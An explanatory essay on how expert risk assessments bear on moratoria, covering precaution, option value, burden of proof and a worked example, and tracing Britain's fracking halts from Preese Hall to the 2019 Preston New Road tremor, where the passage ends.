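# Whether expert risk assessments support or undermine moratoria on emerging technologies

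## What is a moratorium, and what does an expert risk assessment settle?

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, declared temporary by those who impose it. Governments and scientists have halted several technologies while specialists studied the dangers, including fracking (injecting water underground at high pressure to release gas from rock), offshore drilling, genetically modified crops and some kinds of genetic research. Since 2023, campaigners and some researchers have called for a moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable new AI models. Specialists often conclude that good regulation would make the risks manageable. Both sides then cite the same assessment. Supporters of a halt stress the need for regulation, which may not exist yet, while opponents stress that the risks are manageable. Judging between them requires knowing what a halt is meant to allow time for and which questions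 a risk assessment can answer.

### Moratorium, ban and phase-out

The word "moratorium" comes from the law of debt. FindLaw's *Moratorium*, which reproduces a Merriam-Webster law dictionary, traces it to the Latin for "delay" and gives its first meaning as an authorised delay in performing an obligation, such as paying a debt. Its second, wider meaning is a suspension of activity. USLegal's *Moratorium Law and Legal Definition* adds that the suspension lasts until a future event or until someone resolves the matter in dispute. For example, a state might suspend executions until it resolves doubts about the death penalty.

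Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) give a stricter account in *Germline genome editing*, a paper on changes to human DNA that children would inherit. They define a moratorium as "a temporary suspension of an otherwise permitted activity", so they consider a permanent or open-ended moratorium a contradiction in terms. In their account, a moratorium must last either for a fixed term, usually with a clause that allows extension, or until a named event. Its sponsors must state exactly what they forbid, what exceptions they allow and on what legal and ethical basis they act. If the moratorium ends with an event, they must also explain why that event is the right one.

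Ordinary usage is looser. The Encyclopedia.com entry for *moratorium* includes a dictionary example about "an indefinite moratorium on the use of drift nets". An indefinite halt can still be a moratorium if it is presented as temporary, but outsiders then can't tell when it should have ended. A halt's exit condition is the stated event or evidence that would end it, and a moratorium without one differs from a ban mainly in name.

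A ban is a prohibition with no stated end. Its opponents must persuade legislators to repeal it, whereas a fixed-term moratorium lapses unless somebody renews it. A phase-out ends an existing activity in stages, as Germany did with its nuclear power stations, the last of which closed in 2023.

Writers often use "ban" and "moratorium" interchangeably. A 2022 article in The Conversation calls England's 2019 halt to fracking a ban in one paragraph and a moratorium in the next. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, describes biologists' calls in 2015 to hold off from clinical use in human embryos, eggs and sperm as a voluntary "temporary and partial ban". The University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *moratorium 延期償付權* quotes an October 2010 New York Times report in which the White House lifts a "ban" on deepwater drilling in the headline and suspends a "moratorium" in the text. The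 same passage shows that ending a halt need not restore the old rules, because operators had to file new applications, show that they met tougher standards and submit their rigs to inspection before drilling again.

Writers on AI mostly speak of a "pause", which usually means the same as a "moratorium", though some use the two words for halts of different lengths. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short domestic pause in the United States from a long global moratorium that would still allow narrow systems in fields such as medicine. The moratorium could end once humanity had "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe". On its own, this exit condition does not specify whose confidence counts or what would justify it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals to limit AI development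 envisage the limits ending, because broad restrictions prevent benefits as well as risks.

### Four ways to impose a halt

The most formal way to impose a moratorium is by statute. In 1933, during the Depression, Minnesota's legislature gave farmers and householders temporary relief from mortgage foreclosure under limited conditions. It then extended the act until 1942, according to the entry *moratorium*, so the emergency measure lasted about nine years.

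Officials can also withhold permits. LSD.law gives the common example of a city that stops new construction in a district while it studies the effects on the environment or the community. Such a halt has a natural end point, when the study is complete. The US Supreme Court has held that a moratorium does not automatically amount to a taking of property, but a long and ruinous one may entitle the owners to compensation.

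A government can pause an activity it funds by withholding the money. In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly. It lifted the pause in December 2017.

The last form is a voluntary agreement, such as the one by which molecular biologists in 1974 held off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). After a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, a group of scientists suggested that nations pledge to allow no clinical germline editing for a fixed period. According to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*, a country could afterwards permit a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion, evaluated the case openly and had broad agreement at home. Countries could reach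 different decisions. The plan thus combined a fixed period with a set of conditions, including social agreement, which laboratory results cannot provide.

### What a risk assessment contains

Specialists distinguish a hazard from a risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of how severe that harm would be. For example, "fracking can cause earthquakes" identifies a hazard. A statement of the risk would also give the chance of a tremor of a given strength at a given site and the damage expected from it.

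The standard account of how to get from one to the other is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which officials know as the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and the committee wrote mainly about chemicals and cancer. It divided the work into four steps:

- Hazard identification: does the substance cause the harm at all?
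- Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of harm change with the amount?
- Exposure assessment: how many people meet the substance, how much of it, and for how long?
- Risk characterization: given the answers so far, how much harm should one expect, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Assessors in other fields use something other than "dose", but they too have to identify a hazard, estimate its likelihood and severity, and describe the uncertainty about all three.

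An assessment need not include every step. The committee accepted that an agency might act on hazard identification alone, for policy reasons or because a statute required it, and this is often the most that is available to support a moratorium early in a technology's development. Assessors may estimate exposure either before or after regulatory controls, and a low estimate of the second kind assumes that the controls are in place.

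The evidence is incomplete at every stage of the procedure. In the cancer tests of the time, researchers gave one group of animals the highest dose it could tolerate, gave a second group half of that, and left a third unexposed. Assessors then had to extrapolate from high doses to the far lower ones people encounter, and from rats or mice to humans. Because more than one method of doing so was defensible, the committee recognised that policy choices enter even the scientific part of the work, and it asked agencies to explain in writing why they had preferred one inference to another. It considered sparse knowledge the basic problem, one with "no ready solution". Evidence is bound to be even scarcer for a technology that hardly anyone has used yet.

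### Who decides what is acceptable

The committee's best-known recommendation was to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management. Assessment means using the facts to describe the harm. Management means comparing the possible responses and choosing one, while also considering engineering, cost, politics and social concerns. The committee wrote that this choice requires "value judgments on such issues as the acceptability of risk". A moratorium is one of the possible responses, so deciding whether to impose or lift one is part of risk management.

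If every geologist consulted agrees that a gas field has a one in a hundred chance each year of setting off a tremor that cracks walls, a country short of gas may accept those odds while a neighbour with plenty of it may refuse them. The two countries can agree on the geology and still disagree about how much the gas is worth and whether it is fair to ask the people above the field to live with the tremors. When an expert panel calls a risk "acceptable", it has applied a standard that may come from a statute, a regulator's usual practice or the panel members themselves.

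The committee advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, because assessors and decision-makers need to talk to each other. It also warned that even much better assessments would not end the controversies.

One widely used standard of acceptability is the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It goes back to Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), which, as HSE recounts, concerned whether a mine owner could practicably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner is excused from the duty only by showing that these burdens are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

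ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject a £3 million safety valve that prevents £1 million of harm. Under ALARP the regulator may still require the valve, because costs can exceed benefits without being grossly disproportionate. The larger the initial risk, the further costs can exceed benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. HSE offers no simple formula for this judgement. Its inspectors rely on established good practice for familiar work, but new technology may have none, in which case they have to work from first principles, comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

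Reducing a risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) still leaves some risk in place. As HSE puts it, risk "can never be entirely eliminated unless the activity is stopped". The ALARP test governs how an operator should run an activity. An expert's accurate finding that operators can meet the test does not settle whether the public should tolerate the remaining risk.

### Weak and strong precaution

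Weighing risk against sacrifice is hard when nobody can estimate the risk even roughly. The precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before the science is settled, is an attempt to deal with such cases. According to Ahteensuu (2022), its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

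This is a weak version, since it removes one excuse for inaction and obliges nobody to impose a halt. The Wingspread statement, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets the two texts side by side. At Wingspread the trigger is any threat of harm to health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken", and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. In the strongest versions, as Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles* describes them, cost drops out of the decision altogether. (Penn State's course page also reads a burden of proof into the Rio text, which contains none.)

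The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to both the strong and weak versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that the strong version is paralysing, because regulation carries risks of its own and the principle would forbid it too. He considers the weak version trivial because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports replies to both objections. The reply to the first is that most real formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The reply to the second is that regulators did in the past treat missing proof as a reason to wait, as with asbestos. The second reply seems stronger, since it rests on what regulators actually did. The first doesn't remove the difficulty that a halt can also cause harm, which any sensible use of the principle has to count.

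Some philosophers have tried to make strong precaution exact using maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Given a choice between an option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first. That looks absurdly timid unless falling to 5 would be especially bad. Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-makers care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Experts can assess the first and last conditions, but the middle two depend on what people value, so even this formal version of precaution requires value judgments as well as an expert assessment.

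How much evidence a halt needs depends partly on which of these versions a government chooses. The European Commission's communication of 2000, quoted in EnvJustice's *precautionary principle* (2015), requires a preliminary scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern, and measures the danger against the "high level of protection chosen by the EU". After leaving the EU, Britain drafted a policy under which regulators should prevent or defer an innovation only where its risk outweighs its benefits, which the article in The Conversation described as a drift towards American practice. The same uncertain evidence could justify a halt under the Commission's text but not under Britain's. The University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle* notes that governments may also review precautionary measures as more scientific information arrives.

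### Three kinds of legitimacy

People who call a moratorium illegitimate may mean that it is unlawful, that the evidence for it is poor, or that those it affects had no fair say. These are separate complaints. A moratorium fails legally if a minister imposes it without the power to do so under the statute, even if the evidence is good and public support is wide. It fails scientifically if the research does not bear out the harm that prompted it, even if an elected parliament passes it lawfully and with general approval. It fails democratically if an agency imposes it without hearing the people whose homes or livelihoods are at stake, even if the agency has full powers and sound evidence. The Wingspread drafters had this last fault in mind when they asked for a process that was "open, informed and democratic".

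## If experts say the risks can be managed, does that argue for or against a pause?

If experts find that a technology's risks can be managed as long as stated safeguards are in place and enforced, that finding does not by itself favour going ahead or pausing. Which side it supports depends largely on whether the safeguards are in place today, which the finding leaves open. For example, *Shale gas extraction in the UK* (2012), by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, concluded that the risks of fracking could be managed if operators followed best practice and regulators enforced it.

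### The second premise

The argument for going ahead rests on two premises: that the risks are acceptable if the safeguards are in place and working, and that the safeguards are in place and working. Experts supply the first premise. The second depends on licences, inspectors and budgets in a particular country at a particular time, which the experts may never have examined. It can be false because the legislature has not passed the necessary rule, because the regulator lacks the staff to enforce it, or because the rule does not work even when operators follow it.

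The argument for pausing until safeguards are in place also needs an extra premise, that the risks without them are too high. A paddling pool, for example, is safe if a lifeguard is watching, but it may be nearly as safe without one. Experts who list safeguards usually believe that they matter, so the premise is often easy to defend.

Fracking in Europe shows why a finding that risks can be managed does not establish that they will be. *Shale gas extraction* (2014), a report from the European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC), through which the national science academies of EU countries advise policymakers, concluded that best practice and proper regulation could mitigate concerns about population density and water use, methane leaks, and public acceptance. One such practice is "green completion", capturing the gas that comes up with the returning water instead of releasing or burning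 it. EASAC called its full application in Europe essential and wanted governments to make such practices obligatory in licences. But the European Commission's minimum principles for fracking, adopted in January 2014, were not binding. Anyone relying on EASAC's finding therefore had to check whether each country's licences contained the requirement. Where they did not, the finding supported delaying drilling until the requirement was added.

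Some safeguards are hard to verify. The Commission recommended that governments ensure that the geology of each site was suitable for fracking, but EASAC pointed out that there were no established criteria for "suitable". Methane leaks raised a similar problem. One American study measured emissions at 190 gas sites and put them at about 0.42% of production, while the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed 1.5% and other researchers suspected considerably more. A licence condition that limits leaks gives little assurance when specialists disagree this widely about how much gas is escaping. Better monitoring may settle the question, and a pause can last until it does. If nothing can settle it, a pause has no clear end point, and the government has to choose between a ban and allowing fracking with safeguards it can't verify.

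### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much depends on the second premise. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 100 units, but also cause a loss of 10 if regulation works and 400 if it fails. The net result is either a gain of 90 or a loss of 300. If the government thinks regulation has an 80% chance of working, going ahead is worth an average of 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, so the project looks only just worthwhile.

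Suppose that a pause would lose 15 through delayed benefits and the expense of study, but would reveal whether regulation works. The government would then lift the pause and collect the 90 if regulation works, or abandon the project and collect nothing if it doesn't. The pause is worth 0.8 × 90 − 15 = 57, far more than 12, even though regulation will probably work.

Both options offer the same 80% chance of gaining 90. The difference is that going ahead carries a one-in-five chance of losing 300, which is an expected loss of 60, and the pause removes that loss for 15. In general, a pause that reveals the truth is better than going ahead when:

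(chance that regulation fails) × (net loss if it fails) > cost of the pause

If failed regulation would cause a net loss of 300 and a pause would cause a loss of 15, the expected losses are equal when regulation has a 5% chance of failing. Going ahead is better only if regulation is more than 95% likely to work, so a government that is only fairly confident should pause.

The answer changes if regulators can catch a failure early. If they could stop the activity soon after trouble began, they would forgo the benefit and the net loss would be only 40. Going ahead would then have an expected value of 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 40 = 64, which is better than pausing.

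A pause also loses its advantage if the government learns nothing from it. The government would be as confident as before but 15 worse off, so going ahead then would be worth −3. Real studies provide some information but can be wrong. If a study gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, the pause is worth about 44. Pausing remains better than going ahead at once as long as the study is right more than about 66% of the time.

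A government might also use the pause to fix the regulation. If the fix were certain to work, the pause would be worth 90 − 15 = 75.

| Situation | Going ahead now | Pausing first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance that regulation works; the pause reveals the truth | 12 | 57 |
| The same, with a 95% chance | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| 80% chance; regulators can stop a failure at a net loss of 40 | 64 | 57 |
| 80% chance; the pause reveals nothing | 12 | −3 |
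| 80% chance; the pause makes regulation work for certain | 12 | 75 |

On these figures, being unable to check whether regulation works supports a ban only if the government is quite pessimistic about regulation or strongly averse to the worst case. If no study could ever settle the question, the government would have to compare the 12 from going ahead with the zero from a ban, and going ahead would narrowly win. The ban becomes better once the chance that regulation works falls below about 77%. A government following maximin would prefer the ban at any chance short of certainty, because the ban's worst outcome is 0 rather than −300.

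### Irreversibility and option value

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, recognised that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when a decision is irreversible and its uncertain results will become clearer with time. Such analysis compares acting now with never acting, and so omits the option of waiting and deciding later with better information.

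The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the point with a forest that could be kept or permanently cleared for farming. The value of the crops is certain, but the value of the forest is not, because it might contain useful genetic information. If the owner waits and the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If it turns out to have little value, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. Only an owner who waits can choose the better option in each case.

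The quasi-option value is the value of the information that waiting brings. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines it as the value of postponing when one expects to learn something, minus the value of postponing when one does not. In the worked example this is 57 − (−3) = 60, which is the expected loss that the pause averts. The paper also shows that a project can have a positive expected value and still be worth postponing. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the equivalent rule for business, that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information is worth.

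The prospect of learning does not always favour the more flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies exceptions, such as when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later. Even when waiting has value, that value can be modest. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

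It is not always clear what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the idea remains poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. It seems better to treat reversibility as a matter of degree, as a forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, recommends. In the worked example, the net loss is 300 or 40 depending on how far regulators can limit the damage once it starts, and this change alone was enough to reverse the decision.

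A pause can also do lasting harm. The OECD notes that waiting for better climate science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but the warming in the meantime may be just as permanent. During a halt, a company may dismiss its engineers or a country may sign long contracts for imported fuel. These losses should be counted in the cost of the pause. In the worked example, the pause stops being worthwhile once its cost reaches 60, four times the original figure. A halt that officials keep renewing, as critics predict for a pause on AI training, could reach that point even if the first year cost little.

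### Scope and scale

Everything so far assumes that the experts counted all the important gains and losses. Their terms of reference may have prevented this. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering examined the environmental, health and safety risks of extracting the gas. They left out climate risks and the burning of the gas, and did not try to determine whether extraction should go ahead. Suppose that burning the gas did damage worth 95 in the units of the example. Extraction would then produce a net loss of 5 even if the wells were perfectly regulated. An omitted benefit, such as less dependence on imports, would strengthen the case for extraction.

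EASAC did consider the climate, which complicated its favourable conclusion. Gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal when it burns, but a fairly small methane leak can cancel that advantage. Methane warms the planet about 34 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century, and 86 times as much over the first 20 years. EASAC still judged that good practice could keep leaks low, but its conclusion depended on that safeguard, which a review of drilling safety alone might have treated as secondary.

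Experts can be right that risks are manageable at a small scale, but their finding may no longer hold as an industry grows. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering said that exploration might begin with only two or three wells, and that existing British rules contained the elements needed to manage small-scale activity. They warned that risks would grow if the industry spread across the country. Suppose each well has a one in a thousand chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is then about 0.3% with three wells and about 39% with 500.

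New hazards can also appear. The academies expected that a large industry might produce more wastewater than tanks on site could hold. Operators would then have to inject it into disposal wells, which tend to cause larger tremors than fracking itself. Regulators might also need more staff. Without them, each well would become riskier as the number of wells rose.

A small trial, however, can provide information that a complete halt would not. EASAC warned that without exploratory drilling nobody would learn how much gas Europe could extract or whether doing so would be profitable. A moratorium that forbids even test wells may therefore resemble the pause that reveals nothing. If a trial were a twentieth of the size of the full project in the example, its failure would mean a net loss of 15 rather than 300. But a handful of closely watched wells cannot show how an overstretched regulator would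 cope with hundreds, which is a good reason to expand in stages and recheck the safeguards at each one.

### Who has to prove what?

Governments often have to decide before anyone can show whether the safeguards work. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The technology goes ahead if its opponents have to prove that it is dangerous, but is paused if its developers have to prove that it is safe enough.

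European policy places the burden of proof sometimes on consumers and sometimes on producers. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that consumers and their associations must usually prove that a product is dangerous, but that medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. Authorities taking precautionary action may also require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case. edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use* reports that critics were angry that the Commission would not make producers bear the burden of proof as a general rule, while the American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the policy. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts do not think the precautionary principle requires bans or a reversed burden of proof.

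The best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they know the most about the technology and expect to profit from it. If the public has to prove harm, a company may gain by not looking for it. The best argument against is that nobody can prove a technology is completely safe, so opponents could always ask for one more study.

Specifying how much confidence is required would answer much of the second objection, and the worked example suggests how to set the level. If failure would cause a net loss of 300, the developer should have to show that regulation is at least 95% likely to work. The threshold would be 62.5% for a loss of 40 and 99.5% for a loss of 3,000. Regulators rarely have probabilities this exact, but the pattern supports the Commission's case-by-case approach, and the burden of proof should be heavier where a failure would be worse or harder to stop.

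The burden of proof may also change during a halt. The European Commission (2000) said that precautionary measures should last as long as the scientific data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is considered too high to impose on society. Researchers can fill the gaps in the data, but deciding whether the risk is still too high also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

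### Does a favourable review make a pause disproportionate?

A proportional restriction goes no further than the chosen level of protection requires. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) calls for decision-makers to balance the freedom of individuals and industry against the need to reduce harm. Its summary, reproduced in emfs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, states that a total ban may not always be a proportional response to a potential risk.

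EASAC's work on fracking supports a strong case against a halt. By 2014, operators in Europe had drilled more than 1,000 horizontal wells and carried out several thousand fracturing jobs, and EASAC knew of no resulting safety or environmental problems. Academies in several countries had reached similar conclusions about managing the risks. EASAC therefore thought governments should concentrate on applying existing rules properly rather than writing new ones. If licence conditions and monitoring can provide the protection the public wants, a moratorium adds costs but little safety. It may also shift the harm elsewhere, since Europe would continue to import gas through pipelines up to 4,000 km long, which also leak methane. And if the halt extends to pilot projects, it prevents people from gaining the experience that could resolve the remaining doubts. In the terms of the worked example, defenders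 of fracking can claim that regulation is more than 95% likely to work, that operators can stop in time if it does not, and that nobody would learn anything from the pause.

A finding that risks can be managed under certain conditions does not show that those conditions will be met. EASAC's own summary, *No scientific or technical grounds to ban fracking*, attaches the condition "if effective regulation can be introduced". This argues against a permanent ban but is compatible with a halt until the regulation exists. The full statement also acknowledges that the industry was young, that few peer-reviewed studies existed and that sites differed in their geology. In the United States, where the oil and gas industry had long known how to seal and restore old wells, more than 50,000 uncertified abandoned wells remained at the end of 2012. EASAC expected European rules to prevent a similar outcome,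 and they might have, but the American record shows that operators can know the best practice for decades without following it.

Later experience in Britain strengthens the reply. Aczel, Heap and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Regulation*, reviewed the literature on British fracking policy and conducted interviews near a drilling site in Lancashire. They concluded that rules written for conventional oil and gas had proved inadequate for unanticipated consequences such as tremors caused by fracking. Their study was done in hindsight and concentrates on one region, so it cannot show that existing rules would have failed everywhere in Europe. But it does show that "apply the existing rules" relied on a prediction that those rules would be adequate, and that this prediction was wrong in at least one country with long experience of oil and gas.

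The argument that a pause is disproportionate is most convincing against a total halt with no exit condition, especially one that also forbids trials. It is much weaker against a halt on full-scale production that allows monitored test wells and ends when named safeguards are in force. A minister who has already written those safeguards into licences and can produce the inspection records has good grounds for calling a further pause excessive. Promising to do so later is not enough, because the experts' finding depends on the safeguards being in place.

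## How did expert reviews first lift and then justify the British halt to fracking?

Between 2011 and 2022, British ministers halted fracking three times and lifted the halt twice, usually citing scientists. The scientists' view of the main danger, tremors caused by fracking (induced seismicity), changed far less than the policy did.

### The tremors at Preese Hall

On 1 April 2011, a tremor of magnitude 2.3 shook the area around Blackpool, on the Lancashire coast. The company Cuadrilla had just fracked a well nearby, at Preese Hall. It later resumed pumping, and a tremor of magnitude 1.5 followed on 27 May. Cuadrilla then suspended the work, and the government allowed no more fracking while it took advice.

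Both tremors were small. Britain has about 25 tremors a year of around magnitude 2 and three of around magnitude 3, according to the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Each whole step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy.

Cuadrilla and the Department of Energy and Climate Change each commissioned an investigation, and both investigations attributed the tremors to fracking. The most likely explanation was that injected fluid had reached a fault already under stress, and the fluid's pressure had weakened the forces holding the fault together until it slipped. Investigators could not tell whether the well crossed the fault or the pressure had travelled to a fault some distance away. Tremors followed only those stages in which Cuadrilla had pumped in a lot of fluid or let little of it flow back out, which suggested that operators could reduce the danger by controlling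 the pressure in the well.

### Two questions for the academies

The government's chief scientific adviser, Sir John Beddington, asked the two academies for an independent review, which the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published on 29 June 2012. He set them two questions:

- What are the major risks of fracking for shale gas in the UK, including geological risks such as tremors and environmental risks such as contaminated groundwater?
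- Can these risks be effectively managed, and if so, how?

Experts who answer "yes" to the second question must also explain how, so their conclusion is conditional on a list of safeguards. Neither question covered how much Britain needed the gas or what the people of Lancashire should have to put up with.

The academies judged that Cuadrilla's fractures were very unlikely to reach drinking water. The company was working at depths of 1,700 to 3,100 metres. One study of fractures in the United States, Europe and Africa had found that no fracture made by fracking rose as much as 600 metres, and only 1% rose more than 350 metres. The academies considered faulty wells and surface spills more likely causes of pollution, and all oil and gas extraction carries those risks.

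On tremors, they reported "an emerging consensus" that fracking would cause none above magnitude 3. They expected few people to feel a tremor of that size, and negligible surface damage, if any. Britain had long lived with tremors of up to magnitude 4 from coal mining.

Their overall conclusion, that the risks were manageable with best practice and enforcement, rested on ten recommendations:

1. Survey methane and other contaminants in groundwater across the country, monitor each site before, during and after the work, and settle who will monitor abandoned wells and pay for it.
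2. Make sure that the examiner who checks a well's design is independent of the operator and also visits the site.
3. Map underground faults and stresses, monitor tremors, and use a "traffic light" system that slows or stops the work when tremors begin.
4. Monitor leaks of methane into the air.
5. Use less water, recycle wastewater where possible and plan its disposal from the start.
6. Require an environmental risk assessment for every operation, covering the whole life of the well and involving local people early.
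7. Reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, have regulators check the operators' assessments, and share reports of failures across the industry.
8. Work out what staff and skills regulators would need if the industry spread nationwide.
9. Put one body in charge of coordinating the many regulators.
10. Fund research, including research into whether the public finds shale gas acceptable.

Several of these safeguards did not yet exist. Operators had to produce an environmental impact assessment only in some cases, typically when a site was larger than a hectare, and the assessment would describe possible effects without estimating their likelihood. British legislation did not specifically mention shale gas. Once a well was operating, the operator gave the safety regulators information only when it had an incident to report. The academies were therefore describing a system that Britain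 could develop from its existing one.

They also left the decision about going ahead to the government, and climate risks to other researchers.

### The halt ends, with a limit of magnitude 0.5

On 13 December 2012 the energy secretary, Ed Davey, told Parliament that exploratory fracking could resume. He presented the decision as based on evidence, citing the academies' review and his department's own study of Preese Hall, and the government accepted the academies' recommendations. It thus used their conditional finding to justify going ahead on a promise to meet the conditions. The decision is easier to defend because Davey permitted exploration only, each operation still needed separate approval, and, as it turned out, nobody fracked another shale well for almost six years, which left time to build the safeguards. In 2015, for example, Parliament required a year of groundwater monitoring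 before fracking could start.

Davey also commissioned David MacKay, his department's chief scientific adviser, and Timothy Stone to study the climate effects of shale gas, which the academies had left out. They reported in 2013 that British shale gas would probably have a carbon footprint similar to that of other gas and well below that of coal when burned for electricity. But they warned that without a global climate policy the extra gas would probably increase total emissions. In 2016 the Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, found that large-scale extraction would be incompatible with Britain's climate targets unless operators kept leaks low, the country used no more gas than its targets allowed, and cuts elsewhere made up for the emissions from production.

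The most important new safeguard was the traffic light system. Engineers developed it for geothermal projects, which inject water into hot rock and can also cause tremors. Seismometers around the well send back readings during pumping. The operator continues on green, proceeds cautiously on amber, perhaps by pumping more slowly, and stops on red.

Experts disagreed about where to set the red light. Cuadrilla's consultants had suggested magnitude 1.7, but the academies noted that this threshold would not have triggered any action before the magnitude 2.3 tremor at Preese Hall, because no earlier tremor had reached it. The department's investigators proposed a lower limit of 0.5, which the government adopted. Some years later, regulators in the Canadian province of Alberta chose a much higher limit for the shale district around Fox Creek.

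| Traffic light system | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by Cuadrilla's consultants, 2011 | below 0 | 0 to 1.7 | above 1.7 |
| Britain, from December 2012 | below 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 and above |
| Fox Creek, Alberta, from 2015 | below 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 and above |

A tremor of magnitude 0.5 releases about one-sixtieth of the energy of one of magnitude 1.7. The national seismometer network could not reliably detect tremors below about magnitude 1.5, so operators needed their own instruments to know when they had breached the 0.5 limit. The limit was meant as an early warning, since nobody thought a tremor that small would do any harm. Its value depended on whether stopping the pumps at 0.5 would prevent a larger tremor.

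The academies had given reasons to doubt this. Both tremors at Preese Hall came about ten hours after injection, because fluid moves slowly through rock, and stopping the pumps does not remove fluid that is already underground. Traffic light systems also rely on statistical patterns from natural earthquakes, which may not hold for earthquakes caused by people. The academies suggested continued monitoring after pumping and better forecasting models, and wanted regulators to revise the thresholds as experience accumulated.

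### Preston New Road and the quarrel over the limit

Cuadrilla's next site was at Preston New Road, a few kilometres from Preese Hall. Lancashire County Council refused permission in 2015, but the government overruled it the following year. Fracking began on 15 October 2018. Over the next two months it caused dozens of small tremors, the largest of about magnitude 1.5, and Cuadrilla repeatedly had to stop for at least 18 hours when tremors exceeded the limit. The company complained that it had injected only a small part of the sand needed to hold the fractures open, too little to show how much gas the well could produce.

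In February 2019, 49 geoscientists wrote to *The Times* asking the government to reconsider the limit, which they thought far too strict compared with those in other industries and countries. In April Natascha Engel, a former Labour MP and the government's shale gas commissioner, resigned after about six months in the post. She argued that the limit was in practice a ban, and that ministers were listening to campaigners rather than scientists.

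The geoscientists could find support in the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's own review, where the academies had compared the vibrations from a magnitude 2.5 tremor to those from everyday traffic and industry. They had also noted that regulators of quarrying, mining and construction limit how much the ground shakes rather than the magnitude of the event. Shaking matters more to residents than magnitude, since a small tremor directly beneath a house can be more disruptive than a larger one far away. If the only aim were to prevent noticeable shaking, a magnitude limit of 0.5 would be hard to defend.

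However, the limit could still be too high to serve as an early warning, depending on how much earthquake magnitudes can increase after pumping stops. Cuadrilla soon learned how large that increase could be.

Meanwhile, the government lost a court case over the evidence on emissions. Its planning guidance of July 2018 instructed councils to recognise the benefits of onshore oil and gas, including shale gas, for energy security and the move to a low-carbon economy. Claire Stephenson, acting for the campaign group Talk Fracking, challenged the guidance in the High Court. The group had sent ministers scientific work that questioned the 2013 findings on emissions, but ministers had not considered it. On 6 March 2019 Mr Justice Dove ruled that the consultation had been unlawful because ministers had given the public the impression that they were open to evidence on the merits of the policy when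 they were not. The government later withdrew the relevant paragraph of the guidance.

The judge ruled the guidance unlawful because of how ministers had treated the evidence, without deciding whether shale gas was good or bad for the climate. The ruling is a corrective to Engel's complaint because the people who wanted fracking to proceed had also ignored inconvenient science.

### "Compelling new evidence"

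Cuadrilla began fracking a second well at Preston New Road in August 2019. A magnitude 1.6 tremor occurred on 21 August, and the company pumped again on 23 August. A magnitude 2.1 tremor followed the next night. On the morning of 26 August, more than two days after the last pumping, a magnitude 2.9 tremor was felt across a wide area, and some people reported damage to their homes. It released around eight times as much energy as the larger Preese Hall tremor, and about 4,000 times as much as a tremor at the red-light threshold.

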